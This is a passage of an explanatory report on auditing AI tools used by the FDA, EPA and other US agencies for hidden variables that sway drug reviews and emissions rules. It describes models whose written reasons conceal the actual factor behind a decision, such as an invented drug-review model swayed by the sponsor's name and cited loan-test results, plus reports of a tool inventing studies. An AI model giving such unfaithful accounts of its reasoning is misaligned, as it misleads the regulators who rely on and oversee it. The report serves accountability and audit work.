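# Auditing government AI for hidden variables in drug review and emissions standards

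## Hidden variables, opaque models and the two kinds of decision

Regulators in the United States have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) models in work that feeds into drug approvals and environmental rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and its staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews and inspections, as National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides, among much else, how much pollution new power plants may emit. An audit for hidden variables examines a model that contributes to a decision of this sort. The auditor wants to know which facts change the model's output, whether the law allows the agency to consider those facts, and whether the reasons on paper are the ones that operated. (Since President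 Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, for "artificial intelligence" in their official documents, though Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the new term keeps the old one's statutory meaning for now.)

In a hypothetical case, a model at the FDA reads the file on a new drug and recommends against approval. Its written reasons cite liver toxicity, because several patients in the main trial had raised liver enzymes. An auditor then changes only the name of the sponsor (the company that submits a drug application) and gives the file to the same model again. This time the model recommends approval and describes the liver findings as mild and easy to monitor, though neither answer mentions the sponsor.

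A reviewer who saw only the first answer would check the liver data, find the cited figures accurate and have no reason to look further. The problem is visible only when someone compares the two answers. Even then, one reversal is weak evidence, because this kind of model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If changing the name shifts the recommendation in the same direction across hundreds of applications, chance is no longer a good explanation.

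Researchers have found this pattern in other kinds of decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as insurmountable in the rejection and tolerable in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where its decisions within a pair differed, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. A 3.7-point shift leaves most decisions unchanged, so an auditor who tested only a few files would probably miss it.

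The closest published analogue to changing a sponsor's name comes from scientific publishing. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play journal editor and reviewer for ten papers, varying only the author's name and university. In every field, the model gave lower quality scores when the author came from one of two little-known state universities than from Harvard or Stanford. Its recommendations to reject changed less, and most of those effects were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A sponsor's reputation might work in the same way, making a deficiency look somewhat more or less serious without often changing the final recommendation. But neither study concerned drugs, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested in both, so the size of any sponsor effect in a regulator's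 own tool will be unknown until someone measures it there.

### The basic terms

A hidden variable is a fact that systematically changes a model's output but that nobody discloses as a factor in the decision. The sponsor's name is one in the invented case above. A hidden variable can be a proper influence or an improper one. If the number of patients who dropped out of the trial moved the recommendation without appearing in the reasons, it would also be a hidden variable, even though reviewers have every reason to care about it. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave the user of their method to judge whether the shift is improper. For a federal agency, statutes determine much of that judgment. A variable can also be hidden without anyone concealing it, since the agency and the vendor may both be unaware of it.

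A proxy is a variable that carries information about another one and can stand in for it, so deleting a sensitive fact from a file may not remove its influence. Howell and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their experiment. GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten papers, because titles and authors' names had circulated together in preprints and press coverage before the journal published the work. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognized them. A drug application contains at least as many clues. The compound's code number, the list of trial sites or a passage about earlier products could each reveal the company to a model, even with its name removed.

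Two types of model matter in this field. A numerical model is a statistical or simulation model that turns measured inputs into a number, such as a predicted emission rate. A language model learns from large amounts of text and can process documents to produce answers, summaries or drafts. The numerical model has a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor knows what to vary, though an input may be a proxy for something not on the list. The language model takes in whatever the documents contain, including features that nobody thinks of as inputs. For example, two of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favored loan applications written in a formal tone. But a language model can also produce written reasons for its answer, which an auditor can compare with its behavior.

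### Two meanings of "weight"

Engineers and lawyers use the word "weight" differently, so asking what weight a model gives to liver toxicity can cause confusion. Engineers mean the numbers that a model acquires in training. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them, layer by layer, using billions of weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Lawyers and drug reviewers mean a factor's importance in a decision, such as how much a liver signal counts against a gain in survival.

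In a very simple model the two meanings come close to each other. Here is an invented formula that predicts a turbine's nitrogen-oxide emissions, in parts per million, from its load (the percentage of full power at which it runs) and the air temperature in degrees Celsius:

emissions = 3 + 0.04 × load + 0.05 × temperature

Even with two inputs, a factor's importance depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If load in the data runs from 50 to 100 percent and temperature from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius, load can move the prediction by 2 parts per million and temperature by only 1, although temperature has the larger weight (0.05, against 0.04 for load). Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit would shrink its weight to about 0.028 and, once the constant is adjusted, leave every prediction the same.

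A language model does not offer even this starting point. None of its weights is labeled "liver toxicity" or "sponsor", and many of the same weights help process both. An auditor with the complete set of weights would have an exact description of the calculation and still not know whether the company's name mattered. To find out, the auditor has to run the model and either change the name to see whether the output changes or study the internal activity the name causes.

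### Why outsiders cannot see the factors

Some models are too complex to read. *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, a Knight Institute essay on environmental and public health regulation, contrasts mechanistic models, whose rules people write from their knowledge of the phenomenon, with machine-learning models, which derive their rules from large amounts of data. According to the essay, this difference is one of degree in parts of government, because complicated mechanistic models are also too hard for most people to follow, and even insiders can get lost in the source code. Publishing such a model is not enough, because someone also has to test it and explain the results to people who are not data scientists.

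Vendor secrecy is a separate obstacle. The company that built a model may treat its code, weights and training data as property, and an agency that pays for the service may have no right to share them, or may never have received them. This secrecy comes from contracts and trade-secret law, so a better contract or a court order can reduce it. It also doesn't prevent all auditing. Arcuschin and colleagues found uncited factors in commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 by sending inputs and reading outputs, without needing access to any model's weights.

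Agency staff may also use a model without disclosing it. The Knight Institute essay warns that tools which begin as trial and error behind closed doors may "slip in" to inform policy. A sponsor that receives a deficiency letter from the FDA has no reason to ask how a model found the deficiency if the letter doesn't mention a model. Nondisclosure can prevent an audit before the other difficulties arise, because nobody will test a model without knowing it exists. The agency could remove this obstacle with one sentence in a public document, which requires no technical skill.

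Removing one obstacle does not remove the others. If a company released every weight of a language model, the model would still be just as hard to interpret. An agency could also announce that it uses a model that the vendor still doesn't let outsiders try.

### How the FDA reviews a new drug

A sponsor that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits a new drug application (NDA). It contains the results of the sponsor's animal and human studies, along with items such as directions for use, patent information and any data on drug abuse. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's studies, as the University of North Carolina guide *U.S. New Drug Application & FDA Approvals* explains, and does not develop or test the drug itself.

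The review team first checks whether the application is complete, and can refuse to file it if something is missing. According to the FDA's outline, the team then has 6 to 10 months to decide. Each member reviews one section. The medical officer and the statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline also reviews the work. Inspectors also visit the clinical trial sites.

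Much of this work is redoing the sponsor's analysis to see whether its conclusions hold. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an older FDA handbook, gives two examples. A medical reviewer may examine how well the drug works in a group of patients that the sponsor never analyzed separately, or may disagree about which patients should count and retest effectiveness on a different set. Reviewers make these judgments well before anyone drafts a recommendation, and a model that directs reviewers to one subgroup but not another can affect the result at that stage.

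At the end of its review, the agency judges whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. It approves the drug if they do, and otherwise sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining its reasons, which are usually problems with safety or effectiveness.

### How the EPA sets an emissions standard

A drug review settles one company's application, while an emissions standard binds every plant of a given type, including plants not yet designed. EPA staff start with a technical analysis of what control equipment can achieve and what it costs. The steps that follow are public, and the Knight Institute essay traces their basic framework to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a notice of its proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites written comments, which it considers before issuing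 a final rule. Commenters who think the agency has not answered their objections can go to court and argue that the rule breaks the law or is, in the Act's words, "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion."

The recent limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines show how much can depend on the technical analysis. In 2024 the EPA proposed standards for these gases, which help form smog, that would have required widespread use of selective catalytic reduction, which converts the oxides in exhaust gas into nitrogen and water. The final rule of January 2026 kept that requirement only for large plants, because the EPA considered the equipment not "cost-reasonable" for others (Reilly, 2026, *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push*). The agency estimates that the proposal would have cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032 and that the final rule will cut them by up to about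 300 tons.

That change came from a new administration with different priorities. But a numerical model could also affect a judgment about what is reasonable at a given cost. If the model made the equipment look slightly less effective than it is, the estimated cost of each ton of pollution avoided would rise, and a requirement near the borderline could be dropped. Commenters could catch such an error if the EPA published the model with its proposal. In a drug review, outsiders see little of the work while it is under way, and the sponsor may have only the agency's letter to examine.

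### Two invented cases and the order of an audit

Two invented models, one for each kind of decision, illustrate the problem. The first, a drug-application reader, is a language model that a vendor supplies to the FDA. It receives the text of a new drug application, lists the deficiencies in order of seriousness with a written reason for each, and recommends for or against approval. Reviewers see this list before they begin their own sections. This is the model that reversed itself over liver toxicity when only the sponsor's name changed. An auditor would want to know whether the sponsor's identity, or some proxy for it, also affects which deficiencies the model lists.

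EPA staff use the invented gas-turbine model, a numerical model trained on measurements from existing plants, to estimate the nitrogen-oxide limit that new turbines can meet. They base the proposed limit on its output. Its inputs include each turbine's size, load, fuel and control equipment, as well as the plant's location. Location indicates air temperature, which affects combustion, but it may also indicate which company owns the plant and took the measurements. If the estimated limit depends on the company, the model has a hidden variable that is not among its listed inputs. Because the model doesn't produce written reasons, the only explanation auditors can check is the one that EPA staff give in the proposal.

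An audit of either model starts by establishing who used its output, at what step, and for what. The auditor then lists the factors that the law requires, permits or forbids the agency to consider, since without this list nobody can say whether an influence is a violation or good practice. With access to the model, its data and the logs of its use, the auditor can test how the model responds to changed inputs and, where the vendor or agency allows it, examine the internal calculations. Even if the sponsor's name changes the model's output, it may not change the FDA's decision, because reviewers may correct the model or ignore it. So the auditor also compares the decisions people reach with and without the model. The results then go into the public record, where the agency has to defend its decision and a court can examine the defense.

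## Where AI enters drug review and emissions rules today

Public accounts of the AI tools at the FDA and the EPA describe staff using models, or planning to use them, in the work that leads up to a decision. They do not describe a model approving a drug or setting an emission limit. An auditor therefore follows the documents in one decision from the first submission to the final signature and checks at each step whether a model read or wrote anything. If one did, the auditor records the model and its version, its instructions, its input and its output. The auditor also records what other material the next person had, because a reviewer who has only a summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

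A model can change a decision at five points, and a hidden variable would have a different effect at each.

| Point in the decision | What the model does | What a hidden variable could do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting evidence | Finds or ranks the studies and files that staff read | Keep a relevant study from reaching anyone |
| Summarizing | Condenses long documents | Make the same finding sound milder for one company than for another |
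| Scoring | Rates a study, a substance or a risk | Move the rating when the evidence has not changed |
| Drafting the reasons | Writes letters, memos or parts of a rule | Supply respectable grounds for a conclusion that something else produced |
| Sorting objections | Groups and summarizes public comments | Put a strong objection under the wrong heading, so that nobody answers it |

Errors at an early stage carry over to later stages. If a search misses a study, the summary, the score and the draft will all omit it, even though each may accurately describe the evidence it covers.

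### Elsa and HALO at the FDA

Elsa is the FDA's internal AI tool, a language model that any employee can use through a chat window. When Elsa launched in June 2025, the FDA reported that staff were already using it to speed up scientific evaluations and reviews of clinical trial plans, and to pick inspection targets. It could also summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code.

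Early versions of Elsa worked without access to the FDA's own files. Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns* reports that Elsa ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model whose training data ended in April 2024. Two senior officials told RAPS (2025), a professional society with its own news service, that Elsa gave a former commissioner's name when asked who ran the agency. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said the FDA withheld its files because it did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them. Staff had to upload any document they wanted help with.

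On May 6, the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 along with HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 sources of application and submission data. The agency had begun to connect the two so that staff could query the data without uploading anything. Elsa 4.0 could also generate documents, analyze numerical data and run custom agents, which carry out a series of steps from standing instructions.

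HALO makes it harder for an auditor to establish what text the model received. When reviewers uploaded files by hand, the auditor could check the list of uploads. Now software selects the passages, and a reviewer may not know which ones it left out. Custom agents also have settings that an auditor would need to check. If an office told its agent to list manufacturing problems before safety problems, that instruction would shape every list the office produced. The instruction would be in the agent's settings, not in the model's weights.

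HALO could also let a company's history affect the review of its new drug. The FDA may not use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. Skadden, a law firm that reported on a Food and Drug Law Institute conference in May 2026, warns that a tool able to query all submissions could weaken this barrier in ways that are hard to detect. In the invented case of the drug-application reader, a search might return a competitor's confidential data on the same type of liver injury, and the recommendation could change without mentioning the competitor. Officials at the conference answered that the agency does not fine-tune models (train them further) on proprietary data, that it controls which centers can access which data, and that staff can trace where an answer came from. Skadden points out that employees may still accidentally combine sources, which the old systems were too clumsy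 to allow.

Elsa is widely used inside the agency, at least by officials' own figures. Walsh said the share of FDA staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1% in early 2025 to above 80% by the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. A reviewer who asks Elsa to tidy up a memo counts the same as one who asks it to summarize the liver findings in a pivotal trial, so an auditor can't use these figures to decide which approvals to examine.

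### The model underneath and the people in charge

Elsa has probably changed models since its launch. In early 2026, after the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, cut off its employees' access to Claude. A spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* that employees could still use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini. In March, Clinical Leader (2026), citing internal FDA messages, reported that Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its primary model. Gemini is therefore very likely the model behind Elsa 4.0. But in its May announcement the FDA named only the Google cloud service that hosts the tool, not the model, so an auditor would still have to ask for the exact version.

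Because the model changed, if someone had measured a sponsor effect in the Claude version of Elsa, the result would be weak evidence about a Gemini version. Two drug applications that passed through Elsa six months apart may have passed through different models. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, one FDA employee expected the change to "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts."

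The officials who introduced Elsa, including Commissioner Marty Makary, Walsh and acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha, had also left by late July 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, called AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now governed the agency-wide work. The FDA has also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). The top post changed again on December 1, when Sara Brenner, a Kennedy adviser and former FDA official, became acting commissioner (Scripps News 2026, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*).

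None of this appears to have stopped staff from using the tools. On a web page dated November 16, the FDA (2026) still described the tools as part of its work. Several assurances about Elsa, including those on traceable answers, came from people who have since left the agency, so an auditor would want their successors to confirm the assurances in writing.

### The EPA's inventory

The EPA has no single tool as prominent as Elsa, and the best guide to its models is its *AI Use Case Inventory*, where it lists its AI projects as required by federal law and an executive order. The inventory gives February 10, 2026, as the first release date of its 2025 edition. A "use case" is any AI that an agency has designed, developed, bought or used, so an entry does not prove that anyone relies on the tool. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory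 Decision-Making* (2026), written by lawyers, counted 82 numbered items and judged the EPA's adoption "much more aspirational than real." Some of the items are retired or still in preparation, not all are public, and many are for routine tasks such as scheduling and helpdesk chat.

None of the inventory entries described estimates an emission limit. Such a model could still exist, because someone at the agency has to recognize a model as AI before it is listed. The definition on EPA's *Super Intelligence* page includes systems that make predictions, so it would cover the hypothetical gas-turbine model. But the model's users might consider it ordinary statistics and never report it. An auditor of an emissions rule should therefore read the technical documents behind the proposal as well as the inventory.

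### Selecting evidence

One entry in the EPA's inventory, item 76, directly concerns air pollution. It is a machine-learning tool, already deployed, that ranks scientific papers for review when the EPA revises its national ambient air quality standards. These standards limit the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air, whereas the gas-turbine rule limits emissions from an exhaust stack. The EPA relies heavily on health studies to set the air quality standards, so the order in which staff read the studies can matter.

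A ranking tool of this kind typically learns from papers that people have already marked as relevant or irrelevant, then puts the rest in order of likely relevance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search returns 10,000 papers and staff read the top 2,000. If the examples came mostly from large American studies, a relevant paper from India that uses different vocabulary might land in position 2,500. Nobody would have rejected it or even opened it, and the written reasons would contain no trace of the omission. (If staff read all 10,000, the ranking would affect only the order of their work.)

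An auditor can estimate this loss by having experts read a random sample of the 8,000 unread papers. If they found 4 relevant papers in a sample of 200, the best estimate would be about 160 relevant papers among all those unread. Comparing the missed papers with the ones staff read could then suggest which feature lowered their ranking, such as country, journal or source of funding.

At the FDA, the selection happens when Elsa searches for material. At the May conference, Mantha described the method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection for passages that match the question and gives them to the language model along with the question, so that the answer can include references to its sources. A second piece of software, the Model Context Protocol, connects the model to structured databases and leaves an audit trail. A reviewer can check a statement against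 the passage behind it, but cannot tell from a source link why the search returned that passage and not another. To find that out, an auditor needs the full list of search results, including those just below the cutoff.

In a pilot program, AstraZeneca and Amgen are the first companies to send the FDA data directly from ongoing trials, according to The Decoder, so evidence may be selected before a company files an application. If software decides which fevers or shrinking tumors to flag for regulators, it will already have influenced what the review team looks for by the time the application arrives.

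### Summarizing evidence

Elsa's best-documented use in drug review is writing summaries. The sponsor effect in the invented case could appear in a summary merely as milder wording.

The public complaints about Elsa concern a cruder failure, which is that it gets research wrong. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that three FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that the tool had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one of them said. Makary replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A health department spokesperson said CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version.

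The employees were anonymous and gave no error rate, so the reports don't establish how often this happened. Walsh did acknowledge at the time that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. The complaints also concern a 2025 version, which probably ran on a different model, so they aren't a reliable measure of Elsa 4.0.

An invented study is in some ways easier to deal with than a hidden variable, because a reviewer who looks up the reference will find that it does not exist. The same check will not reveal that an AI softened a summary because of the sponsor's name.

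The FDA's answer to both problems is human oversight. In its May release, the FDA said that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation." Taken literally, this is more than a reviewer can do. Nobody can verify how a language model arrived at a summary by reading the summary, and checking every input would mean reading everything the model had read. That would use up much of the time saved. Officials have described the savings as large, with some administrative tasks going from ten days to 20 minutes in early pilots. An auditor would want to know how many source pages reviewers opened, and might be able to find out from the access logs.

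The EPA's plans in this area are at an earlier stage. Item 60 in its inventory, which is not yet deployed, would extract data from pesticide registration documents so that staff could compare submissions. In its October 2025 AI strategy, the agency also proposed using AI to summarize and evaluate some of the studies that pesticide companies must submit.

### Scoring evidence

Steven Musser, the FDA's associate commissioner for human food research, told the May conference that the agency uses AI to help assess, from the published literature, whether substances are more or less toxic. Musser works on food, and Skadden's account does not describe the same use in drug approvals.

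Musser also gave the clearest official warning about such tools. A model may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without weighing the design or rigor of any of them. The number of papers would then act as a hidden variable, and it is a poor guide to toxicity because it depends on how much money and attention a substance has attracted. The 100 papers might all reanalyze the same small set of patients, while the three report large, careful trials. A reader who saw only a verdict of "probably toxic" could not tell whether this was the case.

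He added that answers can vary from one query to the next, which creates a problem inside the agency as well as for an auditor. A reviewer who asks three times and keeps the answer that seems most sensible has added a personal preference to what looks like the tool's output. Only a log of every query, including those whose answers were discarded, would reveal this preference.

The FDA has built an automated system, REN Bench, to check its language models by comparing their output with the agency's own datasets. This comparison can measure how often a model gives the right answer where the FDA already has one. It would not show whether a sponsor's name affects the model's answers unless the datasets contained files that differed only in that name. A model could also score well on average while rating one group of companies slightly too harshly and another slightly too leniently.

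The EPA is exploring a tool that would screen scientific studies for quality against preset criteria. This might answer Musser's objection, since the tool is meant to judge rigor, but much would depend on who chose the criteria. For instance, requiring studies to follow a formal laboratory standard could exclude much university research and leave mainly manufacturer-funded studies.

The EPA already uses a scoring model in enforcement to help decide which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect. The model, Item 78, is the only deployed use that the agency classifies as "high-impact" under government-wide rules, and it was trained on historical compliance data. Plants that inspectors visited often will tend to have more recorded violations, so the model's scores might partly reflect how closely the EPA used to watch a plant. The gas-turbine model in the invented case could have a similar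 flaw if some companies measured their emissions more often than others.

### Drafting the reasons

When a model drafts the reasons for a decision, an auditor needs to know whether the reviewer had already reached a judgment and wanted help with the wording, or read a fluent draft and came to agree with it. The finished documents can look identical, but in the second case any hidden variable in the model could have influenced the outcome. Saved drafts and their timestamps can help tell the two cases apart.

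Public accounts do not show Elsa drafting complete response letters, in which the FDA explains why it has not approved a drug. The nearest documented use of AI is in connection with warning letters and untitled letters (a milder form of notice) about promotional materials. FDA officials acknowledged this use at the May conference, Skadden reports, after having stated publicly that the agency does not use AI for enforcement or external communications. Tiffany Branch, who directs the commissioner's management office, conceded that AI brings its own forms of bias to such letters, as human reviewers do.

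The EPA's public statements contain a similar tension. Its public comments page, last updated in October 2025, says that "responses to comments are drafted by humans." Yet item 57 in its AI inventory is a pilot in Region 8, the Denver office, that uses generative AI to summarize public comments and prepare draft responses. The two may be compatible, for example if the pilot covers matters outside national rulemaking or if staff write their own responses after seeing the model's. In the inventory, the EPA explains that the output is not the "principal basis" for any decision. This is a weaker assurance than human drafting, because a draft can influence a response without being the main basis for it.

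### Sorting objections

A proposed rule can draw hundreds of thousands of comments. The EPA says it may use AI to identify the substantive ones, separate the arguments in them, group these by topic and summarize them. People then prepare the responses, which the agency insists are still based on the comments themselves. In the inventory, a language-processing tool for finding "substantive material" in comments (item 66) was still awaiting deployment. FDA staff in the Office of Medical Policy already use AI to organize comments on guidance documents.

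The risk is in how the tool decides which comments are "substantive." A comment sorter that favored a formal tone, as two of the models in the loan tests did, might pass along a law firm's letter and set aside a plain note from a plant engineer. In the invented gas-turbine case, that note might point out that most of the measurements came from one company's plants. If the tool filed it under "general opposition," the EPA staff who knew the data best might never see it. The EPA tells the public that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters, so losing a single comment can do real harm.

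Outsiders can examine this step more easily than any other because the EPA posts most comments online. Anyone can sort the same comments by hand or with another model and look for arguments that the agency failed to answer. The online record has gaps, including confidential business information and mass-mail campaigns. For a campaign of near-identical letters, the EPA posts one sample and a total, so a letter with an original paragraph could go unposted if a person or tool mistook it for a copy.

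The largest public dispute over this use of AI arose from the repeal of the endangerment finding. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it based its limits on greenhouse-gas emissions from vehicles on that finding. In August 2025 it proposed to withdraw the finding. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reported that environmental groups then noticed the agency's new general statement on AI and asked for a "detailed disclosure" of any AI use in the repeal. They argued that nondisclosure would violate procedural requirements and remove safeguards against error.

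The groups asked whether the EPA had used AI but had no proof that it had. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, likewise reported only that the agency might use it to sort and summarize the comments. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told her that the need for transparency grows as AI gets closer to major policy decisions, even if it only informs them. The inventory lists item 66 as not yet deployed, which is some evidence that the EPA did not use that tool on the repeal. The agency could still have used others, such as the commercial chat assistants that staff already had.

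The EPA received about 572,000 comments on the repeal, according to National Law Review, and issued the final rule in February 2026. The abstract of EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) does not mention AI, but an abstract summarizes a rule's legal effect and would not normally describe how staff handled the comments. A disclosure would belong in the rule's preamble or in the EPA's responses to comments, and an auditor would have to search both. Even if neither contained one, the groups' question would still be open, because the EPA could have used AI without disclosing it.

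According to the rule's abstract, the EPA bases the repeal mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act and did not adopt some other grounds it had proposed. A sorting tool that misfiled an objection to that reading could therefore have done more damage than one that lost a comment about a ground the EPA abandoned.

In supplementary comments on the same rule, published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, states and local governments alleged that the EPA had covertly assigned the drafting of its impact analysis to someone outside the federal government. This separate complaint did not involve AI, but it raises the same issue for an auditor, who cannot assess a document's reasons without knowing who or what wrote them.

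### Deeper delegation at other agencies

Other federal bodies have gone further toward having a model write or judge whole rules. In December 2025, a presenter at the Transportation Department told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to staff who spoke to ProPublica. When someone in the audience suggested a topic, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, though one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and, according to meeting notes, said, "We want good enough."

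Records and interviews with six employees support ProPublica's account of the plan. There is less evidence that the department has used AI this way in practice. One employee, who had heard it in a briefing, said the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies. The plan still shows how drafting can absorb the earlier steps of rulemaking. When someone asks a model for a complete rule on a topic, the model also chooses which facts are relevant and which alternatives to discuss, and staff who only proofread the result may never see the options it left out.

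SweetREX went beyond drafting to recommend which rules to keep. Associates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, developed it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation that the group Democracy Forward obtained through a records request. Under the plan presented, the tool would analyze every housing regulation and recommend that the department keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

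But the instructions to staff made elimination "the default case." Employees had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed. This formally keeps a human in charge but makes the model's errors easier to accept than to correct. With more than a thousand sections to review, even conscientious staff might let doubtful deletions pass.

The presentation also estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to analyze and review more than 100,000 public comments from about 36 hours to 2.4. If these are hours of one person's work, the existing process allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment, and the new one would allow less than a tenth of a second. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews had often taken weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly.

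SweetREX's effect on regulations is uncertain. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, an essay by a policy director and a law intern, states that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the documents did not show whether the housing department had written or rescinded any rule because of the tool. The department's AI inventory does not list SweetREX, so an auditor who relied on inventories would have missed it. A Wired report, reposted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, states that the developers planned to offer the tool to other agencies and that EPA employees joined a call about it, though joining the call is not evidence that the EPA used it.

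SweetREX also shows that the factor behind a model's output may be an instruction someone typed. Its developers set it to look for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). An employee who saw only the word "delete" might not know which criterion had prompted it. The list of criteria would not be enough to judge the recommendation either, because one statute may require an agency to weigh the cost to business and another may forbid it.

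## Listing the factors the law requires, permits and forbids

If an auditor finds that the cost of compliance changes a model's recommendation, that alone does not prove a fault. EPA staff must consider cost when they set an emissions limit for turbines, but are forbidden to consider it when they set a standard for outdoor air. The auditor therefore needs a list of the factors that the law requires, permits and forbids in the particular decision.

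It is safer to write this list before testing the model, because people who want to defend the model can usually find a way to justify any influence after seeing the results. If the model favors large sponsors, for instance, they might argue that large sponsors have more experienced chemists.

### How courts review an agency's factors

The usual test comes from State Farm, a 1983 Supreme Court case about a car-safety agency that had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Under the two parts of the test that concern factors, a decision is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The car-safety agency failed in the second way. It expected many people to detach the automatic belts, so it dropped the whole requirement without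 discussing whether to require airbags alone.

An auditor can check whether a model uses factors it should ignore or leaves out factors it should consider. A missing factor is harder to notice because nothing in the output looks odd. If the hypothetical model that reads drug applications never listed a manufacturing problem, its reports might only look short.

The test applies to the agency's decision, not to each tool that contributes to it, so the hypothetical gas-turbine model can legally leave out cost if EPA staff consider cost before they choose the limit. A forbidden factor is harder to correct later. If it shifts the model's estimate and staff adopt that estimate, it has affected the decision even though nobody at the agency considered it.

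### Drug approval

Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the FDA to approve a drug if it finds that none of the grounds for refusal in subsection (d) applies, or else offer the sponsor a hearing. This makes the list of factors nearly closed, because a fact can count against a drug only through one of those grounds.

Most of the FDA's grounds for refusing a drug are scientific. Its regulation, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), allows refusal if the safety tests were inadequate, the results fail to show that the drug is safe, or there is too little information to tell. The agency can also refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. Other grounds include poor manufacturing controls, misleading labeling and an untrue statement of a material fact.

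The FDA judges safety and effectiveness for the use proposed on the label, and subsection (d) also directs it to weigh benefits and risks within a structured framework. The regulation on the contents of an application, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also requires sponsors to conclude with a discussion of the drug's benefits and risks. So a model may properly give the same sign of liver toxicity less weight in a drug for a fatal cancer than in one for mild headaches. An auditor who listed "liver toxicity" but not "severity of the disease" could mistake severity for an improper hidden variable.

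Three other variables might plausibly affect a model that reads drug applications, and the law treats each a little differently.

**Price.** Price is a forbidden reason for refusing a drug because the list of grounds for refusal is closed and does not include it, although there is no explicit ban. Price also does not bear on effectiveness, since the regulation's test is whether the drug will have the effect its sponsor claims under the proposed conditions of use. Patients who cannot afford a drug get no benefit from it, but a high price does not change what the drug does in a person who takes it.

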